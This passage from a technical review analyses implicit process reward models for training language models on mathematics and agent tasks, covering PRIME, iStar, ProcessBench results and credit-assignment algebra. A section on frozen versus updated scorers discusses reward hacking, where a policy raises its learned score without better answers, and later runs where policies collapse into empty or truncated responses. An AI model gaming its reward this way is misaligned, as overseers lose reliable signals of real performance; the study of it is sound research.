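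PRIME also learned faster, reaching the same training reward in 40% of the steps. Each step takes longer because PRIME also trains the scorer. Cui and colleagues put the extra time at 24%, but the increase in their timings, from 530.7 to 680.3 seconds per step, is 28%. Overall, PRIME still reached the same reward in about half the time.

The token rewards improved three other algorithms. After 240 steps, the average rose from 36.0% to 37.8% for REINFORCE, from 35.8% to 39.4% for PPO, and from 36.1% to 37.8% for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which standardises each reward by the mean and spread of its group. Gains in all four comparisons are more convincing than a gain in one, although all the runs share a starting model and a set of tests. PRIME is also part of verl, an open-source library for this kind of training. verl's *Algorithm Baselines* lists 58.7% for PRIME and 56.7%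 for PPO on grade-school problems with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, a difference of about one standard error.

Cui and colleagues also compared PRIME with VinePPO, which estimates the value of a partial solution by sampling continuations, much as Math-Shepherd does. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, PRIME reached 18.8% on MATH-500 in 1.22 hours and VinePPO reached 18.4% in 13.94 hours. The gap in accuracy is two problems out of 500, so PRIME's main advantage is that it needs less computation. The comparison included no run with only outcome rewards, so it doesn't show how much either kind of step score helped.

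A larger scorer did not help a 7-billion-parameter policy, whose average over six mathematics tests was 32.0% with a 3-billion-parameter scorer, 32.6% with a 7-billion one and 31.8% with a 14-billion one. If PRIME's gains depended on recognising sound steps, one might expect the larger model to do better. But the runs may have been too short for a larger scorer to show an advantage, since even the largest starts with rewards of zero and has to learn everything from the same outcome labels.

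### Frozen and updated scorers

Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when a policy keeps raising its score under a reward model while the quality of its responses stalls or falls. To test whether updating the scorer prevents this, Cui and colleagues trained a separate implicit PRM, EurusPRM, on about 500,000 solutions by Llama and Qwen models. They compared PRIME runs that used a frozen EurusPRM, an EurusPRM updated during training, or the usual scorer, which starts as a copy of the SFT model.

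Cui and colleagues measured the scorer's accuracy by pairing correct and incorrect responses and checking which one had the higher total reward. The frozen scorer's accuracy started high and gradually fell, while that of the two updated scorers rose. The policy's results followed the same order as the scorers' accuracy, with the frozen scorer worst, the updated EurusPRM better, and the scorer that started from the SFT model best. Cui and colleagues suggest that EurusPRM's extra training was a disadvantage because the extra solutions came from other models. A scorer that starts as a copy of the policy is trained only on the kind of text it scores.

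The frozen scorer's decline shows that it became less reliable on the policy's responses, but not that the policy was exploiting it. As a policy improves, it stops making obvious mistakes, and its remaining wrong solutions look more like correct ones. A frozen scorer would then lose accuracy even if the policy had not been trained on the scorer's rewards. One could test this by applying the frozen scorer to responses from a policy trained only on outcomes. If its accuracy fell just as much, the change in the responses would be enough to explain the decline. Cui and colleagues do not report this test.

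Updating the scorer corrects only some of its errors. The outcome labels constrain a response's total reward, so if wrong responses start to get high totals, the next updates lower them. But the labels don't constrain how that total is divided among the steps, so reward could shift from a sound step to a stock phrase without changing the loss or the measured accuracy. Cui and colleagues' claim that online updates mitigate reward hacking is therefore better supported for whole responses than for single steps.

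### What the token rewards add up to

Write $\hat r_s$ for the reward of token $s$, $o(y)$ for the response's outcome score, and $\bar o$ for the average outcome of the other three responses. PRIME's advantage for token $t$ is

$$A_t=\sum_{s=t}^{T}\gamma^{s-t}\big(\hat r_s-b\big)+o(y)-\bar o.$$

The baseline $b$ is the average token reward in the other responses. (The printed formula uses the symbol for a whole response's reward here, but the text describes an average, and the version for GRPO divides by length.)

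Cui and colleagues don't give the discount $\gamma$ for their main runs. In one ablation they assume $\gamma=1$ and describe the resulting formula as exactly their REINFORCE version of PRIME, so 1 is the likely value throughout. In that case the sum simplifies. The paper doesn't carry out this step, but the rewards from token $t$ onwards are the response's total reward $r(y)$ minus the prefix score before token $t$:

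$$A_t=\underbrace{o(y)-\bar o}_{\text{checked outcome}}+\underbrace{r(y)}_{\text{learned outcome}}-\underbrace{q_{t-1}}_{\text{baseline}}-\underbrace{(T-t+1)\,b}_{\text{length}}.$$

The table shows an example response of four tokens, with $b=0.05$ and $r(y)=0.4$. It leaves out the checked outcome, which is the same for every token.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
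| Token reward | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Prefix score before the token | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sum of rewards from here on | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The same after subtracting $b$ per token | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.15 |

Token 2 has a negative reward but still gets a positive weight, because the later tokens scored well.

As in Dense-Path REINFORCE, the prefix score $q_{t-1}$ is a baseline, so it does not change the expected gradient. On average, PRIME at $\gamma=1$ trains the policy on one number per response, the checked outcome plus the scorer's score for the full response, with an adjustment for length.

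The length adjustment arises because $b$ is subtracted once for every remaining token. Suppose two responses both have a total reward of 0.6, but one has 400 tokens and the other 800. If $b$ is 0.001, their adjusted totals are 0.2 and −0.2, so the update favours the short response and counts against the long one. If $b$ is −0.001, the totals are 1.0 and 1.4, so the update favours the long response more. Tokens generated by the reference model score at or below zero on average, so a plain sum would penalise every further token. Subtracting the typical token reward removes that penalty, but it also makes length a multiplier. The adjusted total equals $T(m-b)$, where $m$ is the response's own average token reward, so at the same average a response twice as long gets twice the weight, whether positive or negative.

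### Reward or value

In an ablation, Cui and colleagues measured how much the learned outcome term matters by comparing four ways of weighting token $t$, all with $\gamma=1$ and no group baselines.

| Method | Weight on token $t$ | Average over seven tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | $o(y)$ | 36.0 |
| Separate value network | $o(y)-V_t$ | 35.8 |
| Implicit PRM as a value | $o(y)-q_{t-1}$ | 36.6 |
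| Implicit PRM as a reward | $o(y)+r(y)-q_{t-1}$ | 37.8 |

Here $V_t$ is the output of a network trained to predict the final outcome from the tokens before $t$. Using the implicit PRM as a reward also gave clearly higher training rewards than the other three. Cui and colleagues conclude that process reward models work better than value models.

The last two rows, however, contain the same step scores. Both subtract the prefix score, and they differ only in $r(y)$, which is the same for every token of a response. "Reward" therefore outperforms "value" because it adds the scorer's score for the whole response, not because it has better information about the steps. The weak result for the value version also does not show that the prefix scores are uninformative. A good baseline for $o(y)$ is close to the probability of success, whereas a prefix score is $\beta$ times a logarithm and starts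 at zero for every prompt. It may have the wrong scale for a baseline even if it ranks the steps well.

In the paper's appendix, Cui and colleagues observe that the token rewards have the form of potential-based shaping, with the prefix score as the potential, and that shaping can speed up learning without changing the best policy. This guarantee requires the potential to end at the same value for every response, but here it ends at $r(y)$. Setting the final potential to zero would satisfy the requirement by subtracting $r(y)$ from the last token's reward. The weight then becomes $o(y)-q_{t-1}$, which is the value version in the third row and gained little in the same comparison. The version that worked best does not meet the requirement, so it can change which policy is best. At $\beta=0.05$, a wrong response would need a log-ratio 20 higher than a right one to make up for its failure.

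It is unclear why a learned verdict would help when the true outcome is already known, but it may distinguish between responses with the same outcome. If two responses both reach the right answer, one by sound reasoning and one by luck, the check gives each 1, while the scorer may give the lucky one less because similar reasoning usually failed on other problems. That lower score would provide useful information about the reasoning, though only for the response as a whole. But the scorer could equally give a higher score to the response whose wording is more typical of successful attempts. The verdict also changes how much each problem counts, since the gap between right and wrong responses grows where the scorer is more confident.

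Credit assignment therefore plays a smaller role than the name "process reward" suggests. The prefix scores can make the gradient less noisy, which could explain part of the faster learning. Also, the expected gradients are exactly equal only for the first policy update in each round. Cui and colleagues make four updates per round, and clipping in the later ones can affect tokens differently depending on their weights. A direct test would add $r(y)$ to the outcome reward as a single reward at the end of the response. If that run matched PRIME, the way the reward is divided among tokens would not matter.

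A discount below 1 would give the steps a real role. The sum of token rewards would then be

$$\sum_{s=t}^{T}\gamma^{s-t}\hat r_s=\gamma^{T-t}\,r(y)-q_{t-1}+(1-\gamma)\sum_{s=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{s-t}q_s.$$

The last term raises a token's weight when the prefix scores soon after it are high, so a step that quickly led to an improvement would get more credit than one that came long before the improvement.

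Training on outcomes alone can also assign credit to individual steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with outcome rewards is equivalent to training with step rewards estimated by sampling. When several responses in a group share a beginning, the updates to the shared tokens add up to a measure of how often that beginning led to success. The paper also finds that GRPO poorly handles differences in how often steps occur. Correcting this roughly doubled training speed without any scorer, a gain not far below PRIME's.

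Another objection is to summing step rewards at all. Wang and colleagues describe PURE, a method based on the argument that an imperfect PRM's errors accumulate in the sum, so the policy can gain reward from a few steps that are mistakenly scored too high. PURE instead values a response by its worst step. The objection has less force against PRIME than against PRMs that learn each step's score separately, because the outcome labels directly train the sum of PRIME's token rewards. For the same reason, PRIME has no special way to penalize a single bad step in a response that otherwise scores well.

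### Step rewards for agents

An agent's task may take dozens of actions, and the outcome arrives only after the last one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapt PRIME to this setting. Their method, iStar, scores a whole step at a time, where a step consists of the agent's written reasoning and the action that follows. With $\pi_\phi$ for the scorer and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the latest saved version of the agent, the reward of a step $a$ is

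$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}.$$

The scorer learns from pairs of successful and unsuccessful episodes using the DPO loss. Its reference model is a recent version of the agent, not the model from the start of training.

The most important change is in the advantage. iStar standardises each step's reward using the mean and standard deviation over all steps in eight attempts at the same task, then adds the result to the standardised outcome of the episode. Because it does not add the rewards of later steps, nothing cancels, and it matters which step gets the reward. The step part of the update resembles on-policy distillation with the scorer as the teacher, where leaving out later rewards does little harm if the ratio measures progress.

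Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. The figures are means over three runs, each measured at the point in training where it did best on the validation tasks.

| Success rate (%) | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
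|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| RLOO, outcome only | 77.4 | 86.3 |
| GRPO, outcome only | 80.1 | 85.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 | – |
| GiGPO | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 | 91.7 |

GiGPO assigns credit to steps by comparing the actions that different attempts took in the same state, so it needs no scorer. Its WebShop results had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across runs, so iStar's lead over GiGPO on that task is uncertain. iStar's lead over RLOO is larger than the variation between runs on both tasks.

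The table also includes an independent test of PRIME. Its success rate was 4.1 points above that of RLOO, the algorithm it builds on, but only 1.4 points above GRPO's, a difference within the variation between runs. In a single run with a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, PRIME's success rate was 74.2% and RLOO's was 71.9%. These gains are about as large as those Cui and colleagues found in mathematics. Liu and colleagues did not test PRIME on their other tasks, saying that it works only with binary outcomes. But Cui and colleagues trained it on the fraction of test cases passed, and the cross-entropy loss accepts any label between 0 and 1.

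On WebShop, PRIME kept pace with iStar early in training, then levelled off and fluctuated sharply. Liu and colleagues attribute this to rewards that are too fine-grained for long episodes. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) raises a related concern about conversations, citing theoretical work which suggests that token-level implicit rewards fit the training data well but often generalise poorly. If PRIME's discount is 1, however, granularity can't be the whole explanation, because the first token of a step gets the sum of all later rewards, which is the same whether they are counted by token or by step. The noise may instead come from summing rewards over the rest of a long episode, which iStar avoids.

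Liu and colleagues' ablations come closer to testing credit assignment than anything in the PRIME paper. Each figure is from one run.

| Success rate (%) | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcome only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Step rewards merged into the episode's outcome | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| Token rewards instead of step rewards | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| iStar | 89.1 | 93.0 |

Merging the rewards into the outcome discards the information about which step earned them, yet it produced nearly all the gain of the version with token rewards. This agrees with the analysis of PRIME, in which a learned score for the whole response accounts for most of the benefit. iStar's further improvement over the merged version, 7.8 points on WebShop and 4.7 on VisualSokoban, suggests that giving each step its own reward can help. But with one run per version, some of the improvement could be chance. Standardising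 the step rewards separately also changes how much they count relative to the outcome, and that could help regardless of which steps score well.

In VisualSokoban, the agent sees the board as an image, but its scorer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is a text model. Unless the scorer received the board in some other form, it could score a move only from what the agent wrote about it. It may have learned which written plans, or simply which writing styles, tend to precede success. Liu and colleagues also report that iStar beat "ground-truth process rewards", which reached 87.5%. These rewards are the game's own points: 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing it off, and −0.1 for every move. They don't measure whether a move is good, since a push that traps a box in a corner is penalized no more than any other move.

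iStar's gains were smaller on SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations in which GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how well an agent achieved its goal. Liu and colleagues report improvements of 14% and 48% on the hard scenarios, but these are differences of 0.14 and 0.48 points on the ten-point scale. A Llama agent talking to a copy of itself went from 7.92 to 8.06, and the same kind of agent talking to GPT-4o went from 6.68 to 7.16. The relative gains are about 2% and 7%, and the smaller one is close to the variation between runs.

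## Do the scores find the faulty step?

To test whether a log-ratio drops at the step where a solution goes wrong, researchers can take solutions in which experts have marked the first error and check whether the scorer picks the same step. This is more direct than looking for higher test scores after training with PRIME, which do not show where the log-ratio drops. On the best-known test with expert-marked errors, the released implicit PRMs did about as well as Math-Shepherd's model and much worse than a model trained on human step labels.

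### How a step-error benchmark works

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects 3,400 solutions that twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote to problems from GSM8K (grade-school level), MATH (competition level), and the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the earliest error in each solution, which could be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misapplied concept or a missing justification. A solution was kept only if three of at most five annotators agreed, which removed about 30% of the solutions.

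The model under test must name the first faulty step or declare the solution free of faults. Later steps don't count, because a valid deduction from a wrong value is hard to classify as right or wrong. Let $a$ be the share of faulty solutions in which the model names exactly the right step, and $b$ the share of fault-free solutions that it passes. The benchmark reports their harmonic mean,

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

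A model that passes every solution has $b=100\%$ but $a=0$, so its F1 is zero. Guessing can still score above zero. Suppose a fifth of the errors fall on the second step. A scorer that passes a random 31% of solutions without reading them, and names the second step as faulty in the rest, has $b=31\%$ and $a=14\%$, for an F1 of 19.

A PRM outputs a number for each step, so the tester must choose a cut-off and take the first step that scores below it as the model's answer. For PRMs with scores on an arbitrary scale, Zheng and colleagues used the cut-off that gave the highest F1 on GSM8K.

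Their annotations also show that solutions with the correct final answer had a faulty step 3.5% of the time on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

PRMBench classifies errors more finely. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, PRMBench labels each step with a specific error type in one of three categories: simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. A language model created the errors by altering solutions, and people then verified them, whereas the errors in ProcessBench are ones that models made while trying to solve the problem. Altered text may be easier for a log-ratio to detect, because the changed words come from a different source than the words around them.

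### Implicit PRMs beside other scorers

Zhang and colleagues tested both released versions of EurusPRM, Cui and colleagues' separately trained implicit PRM, on ProcessBench. The table shows the average F1 over the four sets and the two accuracies used to compute F1 on OlympiadBench.

| Scorer | Source of step scores | Average F1 | Faults found (%) | Fault-free passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM, Stage 1 | Log-ratio, outcome labels | 31.2 | 23.9 | 19.8 |
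| EurusPRM, Stage 2 | Log-ratio, outcome labels | 31.3 | 25.7 | 18.0 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Sampled continuations | 31.5 | 15.0 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K | Human step labels | 56.5 | 35.7 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Sampled labels that a model judge confirmed | 73.5 | 55.7 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompt only | 61.9 | 45.8 | 58.4 |
| o1-mini | Prompt only | 87.9 | 80.2 | 95.6 |

The prompted models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better. Prompted models also have an advantage over PRMs because they can write a critique before answering.

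EurusPRM's main weakness is false alarms. Stage 1 passes 42% of the fault-free GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps. If it is equally likely to reject any sound step, the chance is about 16% per step. At that rate, it would pass 36% of the fault-free solutions on MATH, 23% on OlympiadBench and 28% on Omni-MATH, where solutions are longer. It actually passes 38%, 20% and 25%, so the extra steps alone could explain most of the decline. Log-ratios are prone to false alarms because sound steps in the reference model's own style tend to score slightly below zero.

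The solutions with a right answer but a faulty step are a harder test for a scorer trained on outcomes. Across all 521 of them, EurusPRM finds the error in about 21%, Math-Shepherd in 14%, the PRM trained on human labels in 33% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in 56%. EurusPRM may lead Math-Shepherd only because it reports errors of any kind more readily.

More recent work also suggests that step labels help. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a method that beat a supervised PRM by 9.2% when both used the same training setup. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained with much more step-level supervision, still got the best overall result.

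### Why good ranking doesn't imply good location

Two of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues tested each averaged 64.9% in best-of-8 selection but scored very differently on ProcessBench. The one trained on human step labels scored 56.5, while RLHFlow's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on sampled continuations, scored 26.6.

This is partly because the end of a solution reveals a lot about whether the answer is correct. An implausibly large or small answer, or an unfinished last line, suggests that a solution is wrong, even if the error came six steps earlier. Both versions of EurusPRM gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. If every step in an eight-step solution were equally likely to score lowest, the final step would do so 12.5% of the time.

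Small differences spread over many tokens can also separate right solutions from wrong ones without locating the error. Suppose each token of a wrong solution scores 0.02 lower on average than a token of a right one, with independent noise of 0.1 per token. Over 300 tokens, the totals differ by 6 on average, while the noise in the difference is about 2.4, so the totals rank a right solution above a wrong one 99% of the time. But the average reduction is the same at every token, so it doesn't show which step was faulty. The error may be a single digit or sign, and training on the total gives that token no special weight.

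A wrong step can also be fluent. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a model must find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. It correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then uses the false rule $\cos\theta=\cos(180^\circ-\theta)$. The right-hand side needs a minus sign, but the same rule is true for sine, and it looks like a textbook identity. The tuned model and the reference may both assign the step high probability, so its log-ratio can stay near zero.

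### Training every prefix on the outcome

Gao and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between how an implicit PRM is trained and how it is used. In their account, the training loss fits only the total score of a finished response, so it does little to constrain the score of each step.

Their replacement, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every prefix. With $\bar q_t=q_t/t$ for the prefix score per token and $m$ for a margin, the loss at token $t$ is

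$$-\log\sigma(\bar q_t-m)\ \text{ if the final answer is right,}\qquad -\log\sigma(-\bar q_t-m)\ \text{ if it is wrong.}$$

The loss for a response is the average over its tokens. Dividing by $t$ stops long prefixes from getting extreme scores just because they have more terms. The margin pushes right and wrong solutions further apart.

In effect, every prefix gets a Math-Shepherd label based on a single continuation, the one the model already wrote. This requires no extra sampling, but each label is very noisy. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, a solution that recovers from an early mistake trains the model to rate the mistaken prefix as good.

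The margin is also so high that right solutions can rarely reach it. Gao and colleagues set $\beta=10$ and $m=5$, so a right solution clears the margin only if its log-ratio averages more than 0.5 per token. Over the first 20 tokens, that means a probability ratio above $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and at most one in 22,000 of the reference model's responses can have such a ratio. Like the other implicit PRMs, IPVRM must therefore mainly lower the scores of wrong solutions.

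One evaluation on ProcessBench compared a likelihood-ratio reward with two implicit PRMs, the endogenous reward, and the explicit model Q-RM. Each step was scored by the log-ratios of the tokens in that step.

| Average F1 | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 30.6 | 30.8 | 30.2 | 28.8 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 25.4 | 42.2 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
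| Implicit PRM, DPO | 27.8 | 42.4 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| Q-RM | 38.2 | 45.3 | 27.3 | 37.7 |
| IPVRM | 39.1 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 38.3 |

IPVRM did best with every model, although it led Q-RM by less than one point in three of the four columns. With Qwen3-8B it led the implicit PRMs by only about 3 points, so a stronger starting model removed most of the problem without changing the loss.

The endogenous reward scores almost the same with all four models, even though the largest has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. A scorer that detected faulty mathematics should improve with the model's mathematical ability. The nearly constant score suggests that the endogenous reward responds to something else, perhaps the usual position of errors, since its discount gives the most weight to early tokens. It still beat the cross-entropy PRM with the two smallest models, although it ranked last in best-of-N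 selection with all four.

Gao and colleagues attribute the implicit PRMs' low scores partly to a change of format. They trained all the reward models on solutions with the action labels from PRIME's demonstrations, and ProcessBench solutions don't have these labels. That difference alone could make a scorer fail, whatever loss it was trained with. But EurusPRM also did poorly, and it was trained on solutions by Llama and Qwen models, the same families that generated the ProcessBench solutions. The format is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

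The result also depends on whether each step is scored alone or together with the steps before it. Yuan and colleagues judge a step by the prefix score at its end, which sums the scores of all steps so far. If three steps score 0.4, 0.3 and −0.5, the prefix scores are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2. With a cut-off of zero, the faulty third step fails on its own score but passes on its prefix score, so the whole solution passes under prefix scoring. The next table compares the two procedures for Qwen3-0.6B.

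| F1, Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, prefix scores | 30.3 | 28.2 | 19.9 | 16.9 | 23.8 |
| Implicit PRM, step scores | 30.3 | 31.0 | 21.5 | 18.8 | 25.4 |
| IPVRM, prefix scores | 42.6 | 36.4 | 24.3 | 25.2 | 32.1 |
| IPVRM, step scores | 52.8 | 42.1 | 30.0 | 31.3 | 39.1 |

On the two hardest sets, the implicit PRM does about as well as the blind guess described above. IPVRM improves on the implicit PRM under both procedures, which supports training on prefixes. But IPVRM's best results come from step scores, while its loss trains prefix scores. This conflicts with the argument for IPVRM, which was that a model should learn the same quantity that one later reads from it.

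### Error finding and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues then used IPVRM in reinforcement learning, both by adding its rewards to GRPO and through DistRL, a method that also updates tokens the policy didn't choose. At each position, DistRL takes every token with a policy probability of at least 0.1 and weights it by its log-ratio. On Qwen3-0.6B, an average of 1.33 tokens per position met this threshold, so often there is only one.

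| Average accuracy over five mathematics sets (%) | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 11.6 | 28.7 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| GRPO, outcome only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| GRPO with IPVRM | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| DistRL with IPVRM | 16.7 | 37.7 | 4.8 | 10.3 |

PRIME beat outcome-only GRPO with the Qwen models but did worse than it with the Llama models. Adding an ordinary implicit PRM to GRPO lowered Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 14.5% to 13.3%, so training with a PRM that locates errors poorly can give worse results than training without one.

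Much of the improvement over the implicit PRM came from two corrections for prompts whose responses are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Gao and colleagues apply these corrections as they keep updating IPVRM while the policy trains. With DistRL on Qwen3-0.6B, replacing the implicit PRM with IPVRM raised accuracy from 14.7% to 15.4%, and the two corrections raised it to 16.7%, so better prefix scores account for 0.7 of the 2.0 points gained.

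They also checked whether the reward of a single token predicts success. They cut solutions to MATH-500 problems at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens at each cut, and let the policy finish once from each of the 2,500 branches. The token's reward had a correlation of 0.02 with the outcome, about one standard error from zero. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the token rewards identify good tokens, though even an ideal reward would correlate weakly in this test, because one token seldom determines whether a solution succeeds and one continuation is a noisy measure.

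The prefix scores did better. A successful branch scored higher than a failed one 64% of the time. Branches from the same cut differ only in their last token, so most of these comparisons are between different problems, and the 64% may partly reflect which problems were easy.

### Asking a model about each step

An unsupervised PRM also avoids step labels, and it doesn't need final answers either. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, take a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and prompt it to act as a strict judge of mathematical steps. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and read the probability that the model gives to that sign. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of the two signs after step $t$, the score for an error first appearing at step $j$ is

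$$\log p_j^-+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+.$$

This score uses only the probability of the verdict, which the model gives after reading the step, so a valid step with rare wording can still get a confident plus sign. A log-ratio compares two probabilities of the step's own words, so unusual wording can directly change the score.

Gadetsky and colleagues score about 13 solutions together in one text, so that the signs on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. Joint scoring alone would reward giving every solution the same verdict, so they add a penalty when more than about three quarters of the verdicts are "first step wrong" or "no error". They then train a PRM, built on the same model, to choose error positions with a high joint score. The training solutions come from PRM800K, with the human labels removed.

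The trained PRM averages 48.4 on ProcessBench. Without this training, the same model averages about 37 when it scores each solution separately. The gain is largest on the two Olympiad-level sets, at about 13 points each. But in the baseline, the model can answer only with a sign. When Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write eight critiques and took a majority vote, it reached 52.2. The trained PRM needs much less computation per solution, but it does not find errors that the original model couldn't.

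It still scores above every implicit PRM in the tables here, though it is larger than any of them. In best-of-8 selection it averaged 60.1%, and two implicit PRMs averaged 60.0% and 60.1%, so that test again shows no clear difference between them.

The unsupervised PRM was a more stable reward for reinforcement learning than a PRM that Gadetsky and colleagues trained on human labels for the same solutions. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, training with the human-labelled PRM collapsed within 50 iterations, while training with the unsupervised one finished normally. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, training eventually failed with both. The human-labelled PRM led the policy to write empty or meaningless responses, and the unsupervised one led it to write a single sensible step and stop. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a reward doesn't have to locate errors perfectly to be useful,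 and they accept that their model may be worse than the best supervised PRMs at finding errors.

### The overtime-pay example

The direct evidence on rewards learned from demonstrations comes from one problem, the Eliza example in the background section. Li, Vu and colleagues used LLaMA-3.1-8B after SFT to score the correct solution and their altered version, and they show the rewards as shades of red, not numbers. In the altered version, the first "2" of "2.2", which replaced the correct 1.2, is pale. The rewards for the rest of the solution change little, and the wrong total gets a lower reward than the right one.

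The example shows that the log-ratio can fall at an error and that the fall can stay local, but not how often this happens or how many sound steps would score equally low. Li, Vu and colleagues also chose the error themselves, and a model is unlikely to make that kind of error, since the correct multiplier appears in the previous sentence.

An improbable token can have a log-ratio near zero if the reference model gives it a similarly low probability. But its log-ratio falls when fine-tuning makes a different token more probable. Suppose the halfway checkpoint gives the "1" of "1.2" a probability of 0.98 and the final model gives it 0.99. The log-ratio of "1" is then only 0.01. The probability left for all other tokens has halved, so if they shrink evenly, each has a log-ratio of −0.69. The "2" of "2.2" and the "0" of 5 × 0.2 × 10 in the unusual but valid solution would both get this low score.

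Li, Vu and colleagues point to another token as evidence of understanding. The "5" for the overtime hours gets a fairly high reward, although the problem never states that number and the solution skips the subtraction 45 − 40. Copying from the problem can't explain the reward. Fine-tuning may have improved the model's arithmetic or taught it that worked solutions often leave out such an easy step.

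A fluent error would be a better test. For example, a student might apply the overtime rate to the whole week and write 45 × 1.2 × 10 = 540. The step is wrong, even though every number comes from the problem and the multiplication is correct. The reward should fall at the "45" if it tracks sound reasoning, but might not if it tracks familiar text. Scoring many such errors alongside unusual but valid steps would give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, as ProcessBench does for implicit PRMs.

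## Which tokens receive the credit: sound steps, style or surface wording

Suppose the people who wrote the demonstrations like to begin the last line of a solution with "Therefore". The reference model gives that word a probability of 0.05 there, and fine-tuning raises it to 0.60, so its log-ratio is $\ln 12=2.48$. The next token is the answer. The reference already gives the right number a probability of 0.90 and the tuned model gives it 0.95, for a log-ratio of 0.05. A wrong number falls from 0.05 to 0.03 and scores −0.51. Another solver might write "So" instead of "Therefore". That word falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and scores −0.69. If the number's probabilities are the same after either word, the four possible lines have these scores at $\beta=1$:

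| | Right number | Wrong number |
|---|---|---|
| "Therefore" | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| "So" | −0.6 | −1.2 |

The wrong answer in the demonstrators' wording scores 2.6 higher than the right answer in other wording, because changing the word moves the score by 3.2 and changing the number moves it by less than 0.6. The tuned model in this example did get better at arithmetic, but the right number's probability was already 90% and had little room to rise. There is no such limit on how far the wrong number's score can fall, but fine-tuning would have had to cut its probability from 5% to about 0.2% for the right answer to score higher.

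Splitting the scores exactly into authorship and progress shows where they come from. Assume that neither word changes the reference model's chance of success. Assume also that the model always finishes correctly after the right number, recovers one time in ten after the wrong one, and never succeeds after anything else. Its chance of success just before the number is then 0.905.

| Token | Log-ratio | Progress | Authorship |
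|---|---|---|---|
| "Therefore" | 2.48 | 0 | 2.48 |
| "So" | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Right number | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Wrong number | −0.51 | −2.20 | 1.69 |

The progress terms alone would give both right lines 0.10 and both wrong lines −2.20, but the authorship terms reverse part of this order. They raise the score of the wrong number because the tuned model still writes it 3% of the time, while the reference writes it in about 0.6% of its successful solutions.

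These probabilities are invented. Real log-ratios behave this way only if fine-tuning changes the probabilities of connectives and phrasing more than those of the solution's content.

### Where tuned models differ from their starting points

The standard way to check which tokens receive the credit comes from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a chat model answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most likely token, and looked up each token's rank in the base model it was trained from. For Llama-2, the token also ranked first in the base model at 77.7% of positions, and in the top three at 92.2%. The remaining "shifted" tokens were mostly discourse markers, greetings and safety phrases, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight were at unshifted positions. Two models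 trained only with SFT had similar proportions and similar shifted words. The differences were largest near the beginning of a response, so a log-ratio between these models would accumulate much of its total before any reasoning had taken place.

A token's rank under the base model is related to its log-ratio but does not determine it. A token that the base model ranks fourth or lower has a base probability of at most 25%, so if the chat model gives it more than 50%, its log-ratio is above 0.69. A token with a base probability above 50% can never have a log-ratio that high. The largest rewards must therefore go to tokens that the base model was uncertain about or gave a low probability. *Nudging* (2024) found that base and chat models disagree more where the base model is less certain. However, a model can be uncertain between two methods of solving a problem or between two synonyms, and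 the probabilities look the same in both cases.

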